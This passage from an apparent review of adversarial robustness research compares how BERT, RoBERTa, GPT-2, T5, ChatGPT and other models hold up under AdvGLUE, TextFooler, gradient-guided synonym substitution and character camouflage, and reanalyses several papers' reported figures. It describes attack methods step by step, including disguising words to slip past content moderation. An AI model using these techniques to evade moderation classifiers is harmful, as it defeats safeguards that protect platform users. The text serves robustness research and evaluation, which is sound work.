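BERT and RoBERTa have almost the same design. The main difference is that RoBERTa's developers pretrained it for longer, on about ten times as much text. RoBERTa scores 16.5 points higher than BERT on AdvGLUE and 5.7 points higher on GLUE. Pretraining is the most likely explanation for this lead. The choice of surrogates cannot easily account for it, because two of the three were built from RoBERTa.

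Comparisons between RoBERTa and the other four models are less reliable. Every filtered example had to fool all three surrogates, so the surrogates themselves would score zero on these examples. To get the scores in the table, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large again from different random seeds. Across the different kinds of filtered example, the new BERT answered 32–46% correctly and the new RoBERTa 50–60%. Many of the examples had therefore depended on chance features of a particular training run. A model with a different design or different pretraining may share even fewer of the surrogates' mistakes, which would raise its score without making it any harder to fool with a new attack.

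Wang and colleagues answer this objection by pointing to ELECTRA, which was not a surrogate and still scored below RoBERTa. But ELECTRA's low average comes entirely from two tasks. It scored 23% on RTE, where guessing would score about 50%, and 15–20% on MNLI, where guessing would score about 33%. It tied with RoBERTa on SST-2 and did better on QNLI and QQP. These results show that the examples can mislead an unrelated model on inference, but not that the benchmark is fair to all models.

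The models were also fine-tuned differently. ELECTRA went through most datasets twice, BERT four times, and RoBERTa and T5 ten times. Wang and colleagues' tests of three robust training methods on RoBERTa indicate that fine-tuning choices can matter a great deal. Two of the methods, SMART and FreeLB, train the model to tolerate small disturbances in its numerical representation of the words. The third, InfoBERT, limits the information the model keeps about its input.

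| RoBERTa-Large trained with | RTE | MNLI (matched) | SST-2 | AdvGLUE average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 45.4 | 50.8 | 58.5 | 50.2 |
| SMART | 70.4 | 45.6 | 50.9 | 53.7 |
| FreeLB | 62.2 | 31.6 | 61.7 | 50.5 |
| InfoBERT | 39.5 | 50.4 | 47.6 | 46.0 |

The averages differ by less than eight points, but scores on individual tasks vary much more. On RTE, models with the same architecture and number of parameters scored from 39% to 70%. A ten-point lead on a single AdvGLUE task could easily come from differences in training.

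T5's results by type of alteration show the same difficulty, with no consistent strength or weakness separating it from the encoders. On the human-written CheckList items, which test negation and the order of events, T5 answered 69% correctly, compared with 45% for DeBERTa and 38% for RoBERTa. This is weak evidence of an advantage for encoder-decoder models, because RoBERTa reached 67% on the same items when trained with FreeLB. On numerical reasoning, T5 scored only 23%, compared with DeBERTa's 52%. On typos it scored 68%, level with ALBERT and behind DeBERTa at 75%.

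### Attacks that search against each model

Adaptive attacks avoid the problem of surrogates. Wang and Lin (2025) attacked four encoders this way in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, using TextFooler and TextBugger. Three were the base versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, with 109, 124 and 184 million parameters. The fourth, BGE-M3, has 567 million and is normally used to turn texts into vectors for search.

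On SST-2, these models differed little under TextFooler. Robust accuracy was 6.6% for BERT, 7.8% for RoBERTa, 8.6% for DeBERTa and 6.6% for BGE-M3, although BGE-M3 is five times the size of BERT. Under TextBugger, the scores were 28.1%, 31.5%, 39.7% and 38.0%, respectively. The TextBugger scores are more informative because TextFooler's default limits, which Morris and colleagues found too lenient, let it succeed on nearly every example, leaving little room for differences between models. DeBERTa and BGE-M3, the two larger models, did better under TextBugger, but they also differ from BERT in their pretraining.

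As with AdvGLUE, the training method mattered more than the choice of model. Wang and Lin fine-tuned the encoders with TTSO++, which softens the probabilities a model assigns to its answers during training. BERT's robust accuracy under TextFooler rose from 6.6% to 43.3%, while its clean accuracy stayed at about 92%. Some of this gain may come from a weaker search rather than a stronger model, because TextFooler uses changes in the model's probabilities to guide its search, and training that alters those probabilities can remove that guidance. Even so, TextFooler fooled an unprotected DeBERTa much more easily than a BERT trained with TTSO++.

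### BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2

The most direct comparison of encoders with autoregressive models at similar sizes is in *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* by Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025). They trained ten models to classify text as biased or unbiased in three tasks, covering hate speech, political bias and gender bias. For the basic measurement, they trained each model on 600 labelled texts for one task and attacked it on a test set of 1,000.

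The two adaptive attacks, TextFooler and A2T, both replace words with synonyms. TextFooler needs only the model's outputs, while A2T also uses its gradients, which indicate how changes to each word would affect the model's error. The attacks differ greatly in strength. On gender bias, TextFooler succeeded against RoBERTa-large 74% of the time, compared with 27% for A2T.

The next table averages the results over the three datasets and both attacks. The last column comes from a separate experiment in which the models had an extra stage of training. For the three largest models, Turbal and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that reduces the compute needed by freezing a model's original weights and training a small set of added ones.

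| Model | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Initial ASR | ASR after extra stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | 74.4% | 46.5% | 53.0% |
| BERT-large | 340 million | 71.9% | 49.2% | 50.8% |
| RoBERTa | 125 million | 76.1% | 41.5% | 49.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 78.0% | 40.6% | 44.7% |
| GPT-2 | 117 million | 73.7% | 43.9% | 48.8% |
| GPT-2 medium | 345 million | 74.1% | 40.5% | 45.3% |
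| GPT-2 large | 762 million | 76.2% | 44.2% | 44.8% |
| GPT-2 XL (LoRA) | 1.5 billion | 78.0% | 49.5% | 52.1% |
| Gemma 2B (LoRA) | 2 billion | 75.2% | 55.9% | 56.6% |
| Phi-2 (LoRA) | 2.7 billion | 79.4% | 50.0% | 48.8% |

Architecture made no clear difference to the initial ASR. Among the models with about 350 million parameters, GPT-2 medium and RoBERTa-large had nearly the same ASR, while the two encoders, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, differed by almost nine points. Among the smallest models, GPT-2's ASR was between those of BERT and RoBERTa. BERT evidently gained no protection over GPT-2 by reading text in both directions.

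The effect of size is less clear than Turbal and colleagues suggest. In their detailed results, mean initial ASR rose with size in BERT, fell by less than a point in RoBERTa, and fell and then rose in GPT-2. They write instead that it fell with size in BERT and RoBERTa but rose in GPT-2, and that it stayed between 0.42 and 0.47 for both the encoders and GPT-2. RoBERTa's decline comes from hate speech alone, since the larger version was slightly easier to attack on the other two datasets. With 1,000 test texts per dataset, a difference of one point could easily be due to chance. The averages still support their broader conclusion that the two designs are about equally vulnerable.

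BERT-large may also have had too little training data. Trained on 600 examples, it was less accurate on clean text than the smaller BERT, which is unusual for a larger version of the same model.

The LoRA models had the highest initial ASRs despite being the largest. But the fine-tuning method changed along with size between GPT-2 large and GPT-2 XL, so this is not good evidence that larger models are less robust.

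### What an extra stage of training changed

The main purpose of the study was to find out how transfer learning affects robustness. Here, transfer learning means training a model first on 12,000 texts from one of the other two datasets and then on the 600 texts of the target task. For example, a model might learn to recognise hate speech and then gender bias.

This often made models both more accurate and easier to fool. On gender bias, GPT-2's clean accuracy rose from 76.3% to 79.1%, while its ASR rose from 39.7% to 47.8%. Turbal and colleagues report the increase in ASR as 20.4%, which is the 8.1-point rise divided by the initial ASR. They suggest that the first dataset may teach a model shortcuts that fail on the second, or that the extra training may overwrite some of what the model learned in pretraining.

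The ASR rose less in the larger models. It rose by 6.4 points on average in BERT and 1.6 in BERT-large, and by 7.6 points in RoBERTa and 4.1 in RoBERTa-large. It rose by about five points in both GPT-2 and GPT-2 medium, and by less than one in GPT-2 large. Turbal and colleagues take this as a hint that scale gives models some inherent robustness.

A model whose ASR rises only slightly can still have a high ASR. BERT-large's ASR rose less than RoBERTa-large's but ended higher, at 50.8% compared with 44.7%. The rise measures how much an extra stage of training harms robustness, so it can be small even for a model that was easy to fool from the start.

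The final ASRs support an effect of size somewhat better. After the extra stage, the larger version had the lower ASR in all three families, by about two points in BERT and four in RoBERTa and GPT-2. This is possibly because large models need more examples to make use of their capacity, and the 12,000 additional texts provided them. The trend is modest and does not continue in the LoRA models.

### Disguised characters

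Synonym attacks require a model to recognise that two words mean roughly the same, whereas disguised characters make it hard to recognise the word at all. *Camouflage Is All You Need* (Huertas-García, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2024) studied tricks that people use to get past content moderation. One replaces letters with similar-looking symbols ("0ff3ns1v3"), another inserts punctuation ("f-a-k-e n-e-w-s"), and a third swaps the syllables of a word.

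They applied these tricks to the important words in two collections, one of offensive posts and one of true and false claims about COVID-19. They used three levels of difficulty, disguising either 15% or 65% of the words in a text, and varied the share of altered texts from 10% to 100%. This produced 30 altered versions of each test set. The program chose words by their importance to the text, without using the models under test or a surrogate model, so the benchmark is static.

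| Design | Drop on offensive language | Drop on misinformation | Drops after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-only | 14% | 21% | 5% and 2% |
| Autoregressive | 16% | 16% | 7% and 2% |
| Encoder-decoder | 14% | 26% | 6% and 2% |

The ranking of the designs depends on the task. Autoregressive models lost slightly more performance than the others on offensive language but clearly less on misinformation. The two-point difference on offensive language is uncertain because the paper's introduction gives 14% as the largest drop on that task, which contradicts the 16% for autoregressive models. If reading text in both directions helped models decipher disguised words, encoder-only models should have done better on both tasks. They did not, but a difference in pretraining could have hidden such an advantage.

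Adversarial training nearly removed the differences between architectures. After Huertas-García and colleagues trained the models on texts that included disguised words, the average performance drops were within two points of each other on offensive language and equal on misinformation. This training helped every architecture more than choosing a different architecture had, at least against disguises similar to those in the training data.

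Some of the initial losses may come from the difficulty of the text rather than from weaknesses in the models. The hardest level combines symbols from several alphabets with stray punctuation and inverted syllables. For example, "agency" becomes a row of separated letters, some accented or phonetic. Huertas-García and colleagues describe such text as challenging to comprehend, and a human reader would presumably misjudge some of these posts too.

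### The case for testing only encoders

Wang and Lin argue that generative models such as Llama and ChatGPT do not belong in a benchmark like theirs. In preliminary tests, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Phi-3 with 3.8 billion did worse on clean text than much smaller encoders. They write that it would be misleading to credit such a model with a low ASR when it is already poor at the task. They add that encoders need less compute, that a generative model's results depend on the wording of its prompt, and that most earlier work on attacks and defences used encoders.

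Reporting clean and robust accuracy beside the ASR, as Wang and Lin do for their encoders, would address the reasonable concern about clean accuracy.

Their comparison also gives the encoders a large advantage. The encoders had trained on thousands of labelled examples from each dataset, while the generative models received only a prompt, sometimes with a few solved examples.

| Model | SST-2 | MR | MRPC |
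|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, fine-tuned | 91.5 | 85.6 | 84.4 |
| RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned | 93.8 | 88.7 | 87.0 |
| DeBERTa-base, fine-tuned | 95.2 | 90.7 | 87.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, zero-shot | 89.5 | 83.8 | 76.9 |
| Mistral 7B, five examples | – | 88.9 | 76.2 |
| ChatGPT, five examples | 98.0 | – | 76.0 |

Even on these terms, the generative models sometimes did better. ChatGPT beat all three encoders on SST-2, and Mistral beat BERT and RoBERTa on MR, another set of film reviews. The encoders were far ahead of every generative model only on MRPC, where the task is to decide whether two sentences are paraphrases. The ChatGPT and Mistral figures come from other studies, so small differences in this table mean little.

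With fine-tuning, autoregressive models can match encoders in clean accuracy. The 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model that Yang and colleagues attacked had a clean accuracy of 94.4% on SST-2, between RoBERTa and DeBERTa in the table above. In Turbal and colleagues' initial tests, GPT-2 XL or Phi-2 had the highest clean accuracy on each of the three datasets. Both are several times larger than the encoders in that study, so encoders may still offer more accuracy per parameter. That is a good reason to choose an encoder for a product, but it does not justify leaving autoregressive models out of a robustness test. Fine-tuning a generative model with a classification layer, as Howe and colleagues did, also removes the dependence on prompts.

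Prompted models have since improved too, though unevenly. In Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's tests, Qwen3.8-27B and both OLMo 3 models came within about two points of Nie and colleagues' fine-tuned RoBERTa on MNLI, although MNLI may have been in the pretraining data of some of them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Muse Glimmer did far worse. Wang and Lin's warning therefore still applies to some prompted models, but it is no longer a reason to exclude all generative models.

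## ChatGPT and nine other models on AdvGLUE

AdvGLUE's creators tested no autoregressive models, and the autoregressive models that Turbal and colleagues attacked had at most 2.7 billion parameters. In February 2023, Wang and colleagues ran ten models on AdvGLUE for their ChatGPT study. Seven of the ten were autoregressive, with 6 billion to 176 billion parameters by the paper's labels. (Jindong Wang of Microsoft Research led this team. The team that built AdvGLUE is a different one, whose first author is Boxin Wang.)

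### Small test sets and one prompt per task

Because AdvGLUE's test set is not public, Wang and colleagues used its public development sets. These have 148 items each for SST-2 and QNLI, 121 for MNLI, 81 for RTE and 78 for QQP, for a total of 576. They left out a second MNLI set of 162 items and added the 1,200 test pairs from round 3 of ANLI. ChatGPT had no API at the time, which made larger tests difficult.

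Each model received one fixed prompt per task and no solved examples. The prompt for film reviews ended with "Answer me with 'positive' or 'negative', just one word." Other prompts were less natural, such as the one for QNLI, "Are the following question and sentence entailment or not_entailment?" A person who didn't know the dataset would struggle to understand that question, and an untuned language model might too. Wang and colleagues did not try other wordings, and they acknowledge that better prompts could have improved ChatGPT's performance.

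The two smallest models, DeBERTa and BART, cannot follow written instructions, so Wang and colleagues used versions already fine-tuned on natural language inference. Because MNLI, RTE, QNLI and ANLI all test inference or something close to it, these two models were zero-shot only in the sense that they had not been trained on the adversarial items. They also chose from a fixed list of labels, while the other eight could write anything. Wang and colleagues note that this may have put the generative models at a disadvantage, and they processed some of the answers by hand.

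### The results

The table gives the percentages that Wang and colleagues report as attack success rates, with their own labels for model size. Lower is better.

| Model | Parameters | SST-2 | QQP | QNLI | RTE | MNLI | ANLI round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | – | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| DeBERTa-L | 435 million | 66.9 | 39.7 | 46.6 | 60.5 | 64.5 | 69.3 |
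| BART-L | 407 million | 56.1 | 62.8 | 52.0 | 56.8 | 58.7 | 57.7 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 48.7 | 59.0 | 50.0 | 56.8 | 73.6 | 66.5 |
| Flan-T5-L | 11 billion | 40.5 | 59.0 | 50.0 | 56.8 | 48.8 | 68.6 |
| GPT-NeoX | 20 billion | 52.7 | 56.4 | 54.0 | 48.1 | 59.5 | 70.0 |
| OPT | 66 billion | 47.6 | 53.9 | 52.7 | 58.0 | 60.3 | 58.3 |
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 48.7 | 59.0 | 50.0 | 56.8 | 73.6 | 66.5 |
| text-davinci-002 | 175 billion | 46.0 | 28.2 | 45.3 | 35.8 | 54.6 | 68.8 |
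| text-davinci-003 | 175 billion | 44.6 | 55.1 | 38.5 | 34.6 | 44.6 | 62.9 |
| ChatGPT | 175 billion | 39.9 | 18.0 | 34.5 | 24.7 | 32.2 | 55.3 |

These "attack success rates" are almost certainly plain error rates. Calculating an attack success rate requires each model's answers to the clean versions of the items, but the AdvGLUE development data do not include clean versions, and ANLI has none.

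The figures also fit plain error rates. Of the 50 AdvGLUE figures in the table, 49 match a whole number of wrong answers out of the full set to within a tenth of a point. ChatGPT's 32.2% on MNLI, for example, is 39 out of 121. True attack success rates would have a different denominator for each model and would rarely match so well. The exception, OPT's 47.6% on SST-2, matches 70 out of 147, as if one item had been lost. The random-guessing row fits both readings. A model that guesses afresh each time would get half of its correct two-label answers wrong on a second try, so its true attack success rate would also be 50%.

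If the figures are read as error rates, they add up to 183 errors for ChatGPT over the 576 AdvGLUE items, 248 for text-davinci-003, 252 for text-davinci-002 and 285 for Flan-T5. The other six models made between 310 and 327 errors each. Random guessing would produce about 308 errors, typically between 285 and 331. Only the three OpenAI models clearly did better than guessing, and Flan-T5 was borderline.

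ChatGPT's overall lead is unlikely to be due to chance. Its error rate of 32% has a 95% confidence interval of 28–36%, compared with 39–47% for text-davinci-003. On one round of ANLI, it answered 44.7% of the pairs correctly, about the same as the 44.4% that Nie and colleagues' much smaller RoBERTa scored after training on ANLI.

The four open autoregressive models range from 6 billion to 176 billion parameters. The smallest and the largest made the same number of errors, and the two in between made only slightly fewer. As with the smaller GPT-3 models on ANLI, scores at chance level may only mean that the models could not do the task from a prompt, so these results do not show that size has no effect on robustness.

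DeBERTa's score on SST-2, by contrast, is much worse than chance. It got 99 of 148 reviews wrong, where random guessing would get about 74 wrong. To do that badly, the model must have been responding to the reviews' content, so the altered text was misleading it. AdvGLUE's automatic examples had to fool BERT and RoBERTa, and DeBERTa is a similar encoder, so it may share some of their mistakes. Its training also matters. The DeBERTa that AdvGLUE's creators fine-tuned separately on each task scored 60.9% on the hidden test set, while the one tested here answered only 43% of the development items correctly.

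The study does not measure how well the ten models do on clean text, so ChatGPT's lead could mean that it is harder to fool, or only that it is better at sentiment and inference tasks in general. Testing each model on the clean and attacked versions of every item would help to separate these explanations. *Decomposed Trust* (2025), which tests compressed language models, does this with AdvGLUE++, a later extension of AdvGLUE, and subtracts each model's accuracy on the attacked items from its accuracy on the clean ones.

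A few of the items may also be unfair. Wang and colleagues list some that ChatGPT got wrong. It was clearly mistaken in judging that two questions about the best things to do in "Hog Kong" and Hong Kong were not equivalent. But it also called the review "i think you 're here for raunchy college humor" negative, as did text-davinci-003. The dataset labels that review positive, and a human reader could reasonably be unsure. On sets this small, a handful of doubtful labels can shift a score by several points.

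### Four models labelled 175 or 176 billion

The clearest result about size comes from the four largest models. Their nominal parameter counts are almost the same, but their error rates on QQP range from 18.0% to 59.0%. The range across all ten models is only slightly wider, from 18.0% to 62.8%.

With 78 questions, each error rate is uncertain. The intervals below use Wilson's method, which works well for small samples.

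| Model | Wrong answers on QQP | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 14 of 78 | 18.0% | 11–28% |
| text-davinci-002 | 22 of 78 | 28.2% | 19–39% |
| text-davinci-003 | 43 of 78 | 55.1% | 44–66% |
| BLOOM | 46 of 78 | 59.0% | 48–69% |

ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 differ by 29 questions, and their intervals are far apart. ChatGPT and text-davinci-002 differ by only eight questions, and their intervals overlap, so chance could account for that gap. A question-by-question comparison would be a sharper test, but it would require the models' individual answers. The intervals cover only the uncertainty from having few questions, not how much the scores might change with a different prompt.

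On QQP, text-davinci-003 did far worse than text-davinci-002, but the two performed almost equally over all five AdvGLUE tasks because text-davinci-003 made 12 fewer errors on MNLI and 10 fewer on QNLI. A large deficit on a single task is more likely to come from how the model interpreted the instruction in that task's prompt than from a general weakness against adversarial text.

The size labels are uncertain. OpenAI published a figure of 175 billion parameters for GPT-3 and appears never to have confirmed it for ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues list that figure for ChatGPT in their table, although they also write that OpenAI had not released the model's technical details. They describe the two text-davinci models as based on GPT-3, so 175 billion is a reasonable guess for those two. If the labels are right, models of the same size can have very different error rates on adversarial text. ChatGPT's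 lead over BLOOM would be even harder to attribute to size if ChatGPT was smaller than its label.

Training is the more likely explanation, but the study cannot show which part of ChatGPT's training was responsible. ChatGPT may also have seen some of the test items, since AdvGLUE and ANLI were both released before 2022. Wang and colleagues used only datasets from 2022 in their tests on unfamiliar kinds of text because they feared ChatGPT had trained on older ones.

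ChatGPT did not lead on every task. Wang and colleagues also had the OpenAI models translate 30 AdvGLUE sentences into Chinese and scored them with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. Text-davinci-003 scored 30.6, ChatGPT 26.3 and text-davinci-002 25.0, though 30 sentences are too few for a firm ranking.

### Two identical rows

GPT-J and BLOOM have identical scores on each of the six adversarial sets, even though they come from different developers and BLOOM is multilingual and has almost thirty times as many parameters. Two models that were actually performing the tasks would almost never match so exactly.

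The most likely explanation is that both models gave the same answer to every item in a set, or that the scoring recorded their answers that way. Their error rate would then depend only on how many items have that label. The public description of the development data lists the number of items in each set but not the number with each label. The label shares in the original GLUE development sets, given in *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023), offer a rough check.

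| Set | Correct answers by GPT-J and BLOOM | Closest label share in ordinary GLUE |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 76 of 148 (51.4%) | 50.9% |
| QQP | 32 of 78 (41.0%) | 36.8% |
| MNLI | 32 of 121 (26.4%) | 31.8% |
| QNLI | 74 of 148 (50.0%) | 49.5% or 50.5% |
| RTE | 35 of 81 (43.2%) | 47.3% |

Every difference is small enough to be due to chance in sets of this size. The match is weak evidence, though, because any model near chance level would have similar scores, and AdvGLUE's selection of items could have changed the label shares. On ANLI, the two models got 402 of 1,200 pairs right, about a third, which is the expected score for always giving the same answer when three labels are about equally common.

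The same scores recur in other rows, which is stronger evidence. BART and Flan-T5 also got exactly 46 of the 81 RTE items wrong, and Flan-T5 matches GPT-J and BLOOM on QQP and QNLI as well. If 46 of the RTE items have one label and 35 the other, any model that always gives the rarer label will make 46 errors.

A copying error is the other obvious possibility. In the results table on the study's code page, which Microsoft hosts, the two rows differ slightly. BLOOM's error on QNLI is 49.7%, while GPT-J's is 50.0%. The two models also scored differently on a medical diagnosis test, at 2.4 and 0.1 out of 100. Copying a whole row by mistake would have made these figures match too, but a partial copying error remains possible.

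The constant answers could come from the models or from the scoring. An untuned model given an odd prompt might repeat the same label whatever the input. A scoring program would produce the same pattern if it assigned a default label to unreadable answers or searched carelessly for label names. On QQP, QNLI and RTE, one label contains the other ("entailment" is part of "not_entailment"), so a program that searched only for the shorter word would record both answers as the same label. Flan-T5 ties with GPT-J and BLOOM on these three tasks. This is conjecture, and OPT and GPT-NeoX do not show the pattern. Microsoft warns on its page that running the code will not reproduce the final results, because the models' outputs need manual processing.

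If these two models gave constant answers, their results don't measure robustness. A model that always answers "positive" would have a true attack success rate of zero, because no alteration to the input could change its answer, but it would be useless as a classifier.

Constant answers would also change how to read other models' scores. Wang and colleagues were surprised that DeBERTa, with a 39.7% error rate on QQP, beat much larger models, and they took this as a sign that fine-tuning on related tasks helps. DeBERTa got 31 of 78 answers wrong. If GPT-J and BLOOM always gave the rarer label, a model that always gave the more common one would have got 32 wrong.

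### Flan-T5 and the case for instruction tuning

Wang and colleagues conclude from Flan-T5's results that instruction tuning benefits large language models. They write that the model performed about as well as text-davinci-002 with far fewer parameters.

Flan-T5's advantage over GPT-J and BLOOM, which had no instruction tuning, comes mostly from MNLI, where it made 59 errors to their 89. That gap is too large to be chance. On SST-2 it made 60 errors to their 72, which could be chance. It ties with them on QQP, QNLI and RTE and does slightly worse on ANLI. GPT-J and BLOOM probably weren't doing the MNLI task at all, so random guessing is a better comparison. Flan-T5's 48.8% error on MNLI, with an interval of 40–58%, is still clearly better than the 66.7% expected from guessing. It could evidently follow the MNLI prompt and often apply it to altered text.

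Flan-T5 performed about as well as text-davinci-002 on four of the six sets. On QQP and RTE, it made 46 errors each, while text-davinci-002 made 22 and 29. Even if the two models had tied on every set, we could learn little from this about instruction tuning, because Wang and colleagues say text-davinci-002 also follows instructions more faithfully than earlier models. Comparing two such models cannot show how either would have performed without that training.

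It is also unclear which model the Flan-T5 row describes. The paper calls it "Flan-T5-L (11 B)" and explains that L stands for "large", but T5-Large is much smaller than that. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) lists T5-Large at 737 million parameters and T5-XXL at 11.3 billion. The row could describe a model about 16 times smaller than GPT-3 or one more than 200 times smaller.

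Microsoft's code page lists the same adversarial scores under the name "T5 (11 B)", without "Flan", except that the QNLI score is 49.7% instead of 50.0%. If that name is correct, the model had no instruction tuning and the row cannot support the claim. But the name is probably an abbreviation, since the paper discusses Flan-T5 throughout. The parameter count on both pages also makes the 11-billion version more likely than the small one.

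The code page has a row missing from the paper, for the 11-billion-parameter version of BigScience's instruction-tuned model T0. T0's error rate was 36.5% on SST-2, 60.3% on QQP, 49.7% on QNLI, 56.8% on RTE, 72.7% on MNLI and 77.2% on ANLI.

An earlier version of the paper's table evidently included T0. Wang and colleagues write that ChatGPT beat all other models on five of the six adversarial tasks, and they mark its SST-2 score as second best, but in the published table ChatGPT is best on all six. Both statements make sense only if T0, with 36.5% on SST-2, is included. The paper's Flan-T5 scores on product reviews and medical diagnosis match the code page's scores for T0, so the rows may also have been mixed up when T0 was removed.

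The missing row, T0's, weakens the case for instruction tuning. T0 made about 309 errors on the AdvGLUE items, no better than guessing, and on ANLI it did worse than every other model and well below chance. Its QQP score is especially odd, because its tuning mixture included clean QQP questions, yet it got 47 of 78 wrong. The adversarial changes or the unfamiliar prompt may have misled it, or its answers may have been misread. Testing it on clean questions with the same prompt would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

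The results for ChatGPT and the text-davinci models are the better evidence that instruction tuning improves accuracy on adversarial text. All three models clearly did better than guessing across the five AdvGLUE tasks, while the untuned autoregressive models did not. But OpenAI's models also differ from the open ones in pretraining data and in other ways that OpenAI has not disclosed. To isolate the effect of tuning, a study would have to compare Flan-T5 with the untuned T5 of the same size, on clean and altered versions of the same items.

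### AdvGLUE since 2023

Researchers still use AdvGLUE, but published scores for 2025 and 2026 models that could extend the table above are hard to find. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) lists AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++ among the standard benchmarks and describes AdvGLUE++ as larger and aimed at newer models. *aiXamine* (2025), an automated safety test for language models, uses both. Its documentation describes the AdvGLUE++ items as tailored to GPT-like models, whereas the original items targeted BERT and RoBERTa. A robustness score that combines the two benchmarks would not be comparable with the 2023 results.

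New scores on the development sets would also be hard to interpret. The items and their labels have been public for years, so current models may have trained on them. The sets are also too small to distinguish between strong models. For example, the difference between 90% and 93% accuracy on the 576 items is about 17 items, which could be due to chance.

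## T5, Flan-T5, OPT and Llama under synonym substitution

In 2024, Yang and colleagues compared Flan-T5 with untuned T5 on clean and attacked text, which the ChatGPT study had not done. They also attacked two autoregressive families, OPT and Llama, so their study covers size, architecture and instruction tuning. They fine-tuned every model on each task before attacking it. Every model then answered at least 80% of the clean inputs correctly, whereas some of the models tested on AdvGLUE could not do the task.

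### Thirteen models and five tasks

The five T5 models range from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, the six OPT models range from 125 million to 13 billion, and the two Llama models have 7 billion and 13 billion. Each model received a text with a short question, such as "Choose the sentiment of this review?", and wrote the label as its answer.

| Task | What the model decides | Labels | Average length in words |
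|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Whether a film review is positive | 2 | 279 |
| SST-2 | Whether a sentence from a film review is positive | 2 | 20 |
| MRPC | Whether two news sentences mean the same | 2 | 53 |
| AGNews | The topic of a news item | 4 | 44 |
| DBpedia | The category of an encyclopedia entry | 14 | 55 |

### How the attack picks words

The attack is adaptive and swaps words for near-synonyms, one at a time. It needs access to the model's weights. Yang and colleagues adapted it from an attack that Meng and Wattenhofer (2020) introduced in *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*. It works in four steps:

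1. Find an influential word. A language model represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding. The attack calculates the gradient v, the direction in which a small change to these numbers would increase the model's error fastest, and uses it to choose a word.
2. List possible replacements, and discard any whose embedding is too different from that of the original word.
3. Try each remaining replacement. If e is the vector for the text before the replacement and e′ the vector after it, the attack computes (e′ − e) · v / ‖v‖, which measures how far the text has moved in the harmful direction. It keeps the replacement with the largest value.
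4. Repeat, up to N times.

Yang and colleagues don't report N or the similarity limit, although both affect how often the attack succeeds and how much sense the altered text makes. In *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks*, Meng, Dong and colleagues (2021) required a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 (identical vectors score 1) and replaced at most 20 words. The original attack allowed up to 50 on IMDB and 25 on AGNews.

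It is also unclear where the replacements come from. The original attack took synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, and used DeepFool, a method from image research, to find the smallest change that produces a wrong answer. Yang and colleagues write that DeepFool identifies the candidate words, but it was not designed to do that.

### An altered pair with a doubtful label

In one published example from MRPC, both original sentences report that road crews worked to install a new culvert so that motorists could use the eastbound lanes. The attack replaced "culvert" with "drains" in one sentence and "septic" in the other, producing "mount a nouvelle drains" and "install a newer septic". A culvert carries water under a road, while "septic" suggests sewage, so a careful reader could decide that the two crews are doing different jobs. Yang and colleagues do not print the correct label, but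 if it was "same meaning", the attack has arguably changed the right answer.

Paraphrase tasks are especially prone to this problem because changing a word in only one of the two sentences can make their meanings diverge, even if the replacement is an acceptable synonym.

The example replaces 16 of the pair's 48 words, or a third, far more than the 5.3% average for the same OPT model on MRPC. In a much milder example from AGNews, "music" becomes "melody" and "makers" becomes "manufacturers", and the text is still clearly a technology story. The example labelled IMDB is a restaurant review, so it must come from another dataset.

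Yang and colleagues do not report having human readers check the altered texts, but two earlier studies from the same university suggest that heavily altered texts are less reliable. Meng and Wattenhofer asked people to label 100 original and 100 altered texts from each of two datasets. On IMDB, where their attack replaced about 3% of the words, people correctly labelled 92% of the original reviews and 90% of the altered ones. On AGNews, where it replaced about 15%, their accuracy fell from 90% to 81%. In Yang and colleagues' tests of T5 on IMDB, the attack replaced 7–14% of the words.

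Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) used a stricter standard in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. They asked crowdworkers whether individual replacements preserved the meaning of a passage. For TextFooler, the best-rated of the four attacks they studied, only 24% of replacements reached the equivalent of "somewhat agree". If replacements are independent, a text has a 24% chance of keeping its meaning after one replacement, 6% after two and 0.3% after four. Hauser and colleagues estimate that 96–99% of successful attacks change the meaning, given the number of words each attack replaces. The correct label can stay the same when the meaning changes, so these figures overstate the share of unfair items. They still show why a model whose inputs had more words replaced may have faced more unfair items.

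### Two faulty rows for the largest T5

Two of the results for T5 with 11 billion parameters need correcting before any comparison.

On IMDB, the main results give the largest T5 model an ASR of 66.0%. A separate table comparing T5 with Flan-T5 lists the same row of four figures under Flan-T5 and gives T5 an ASR of 47.5%. The two tables have matching T5 results at the four smaller sizes. The most likely explanation is that someone copied Flan-T5's row into the main results by mistake, but the main results could also be correct, with the names of the two largest models swapped in the comparison. The clean accuracies, 93.5% and 91.2%, would be plausible for either model.

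The reported attack success rate (ASR) on AGNews is 15.3%. The model's clean accuracy was 92.12% and its robust accuracy was 84.69%, which implies an ASR of (92.12 − 84.69) / 92.12, or about 8.1%. The reported figure matches 100 − 84.69, so it is the error rate under attack. The other 64 ASRs in the main results are within one percentage point of the values implied by their accuracies.

Both errors are in the workshop version of the paper and in the revision of September 2024.

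### Where size helped

The next table gives the ASR for three of the five tasks. Lower is better.

| Model | Parameters | IMDB | SST-2 | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 60 million | 84.9% | 73.0% | 59.5% |
| T5 | 220 million | 94.6% | 86.2% | 58.2% |
| T5 | 770 million | 83.1% | 94.0% | 24.6% |
| T5 | 3 billion | 64.4% | 84.4% | 13.2% |
| T5 | 11 billion | 47.5% or 66.0% | 76.7% | 11.1% |
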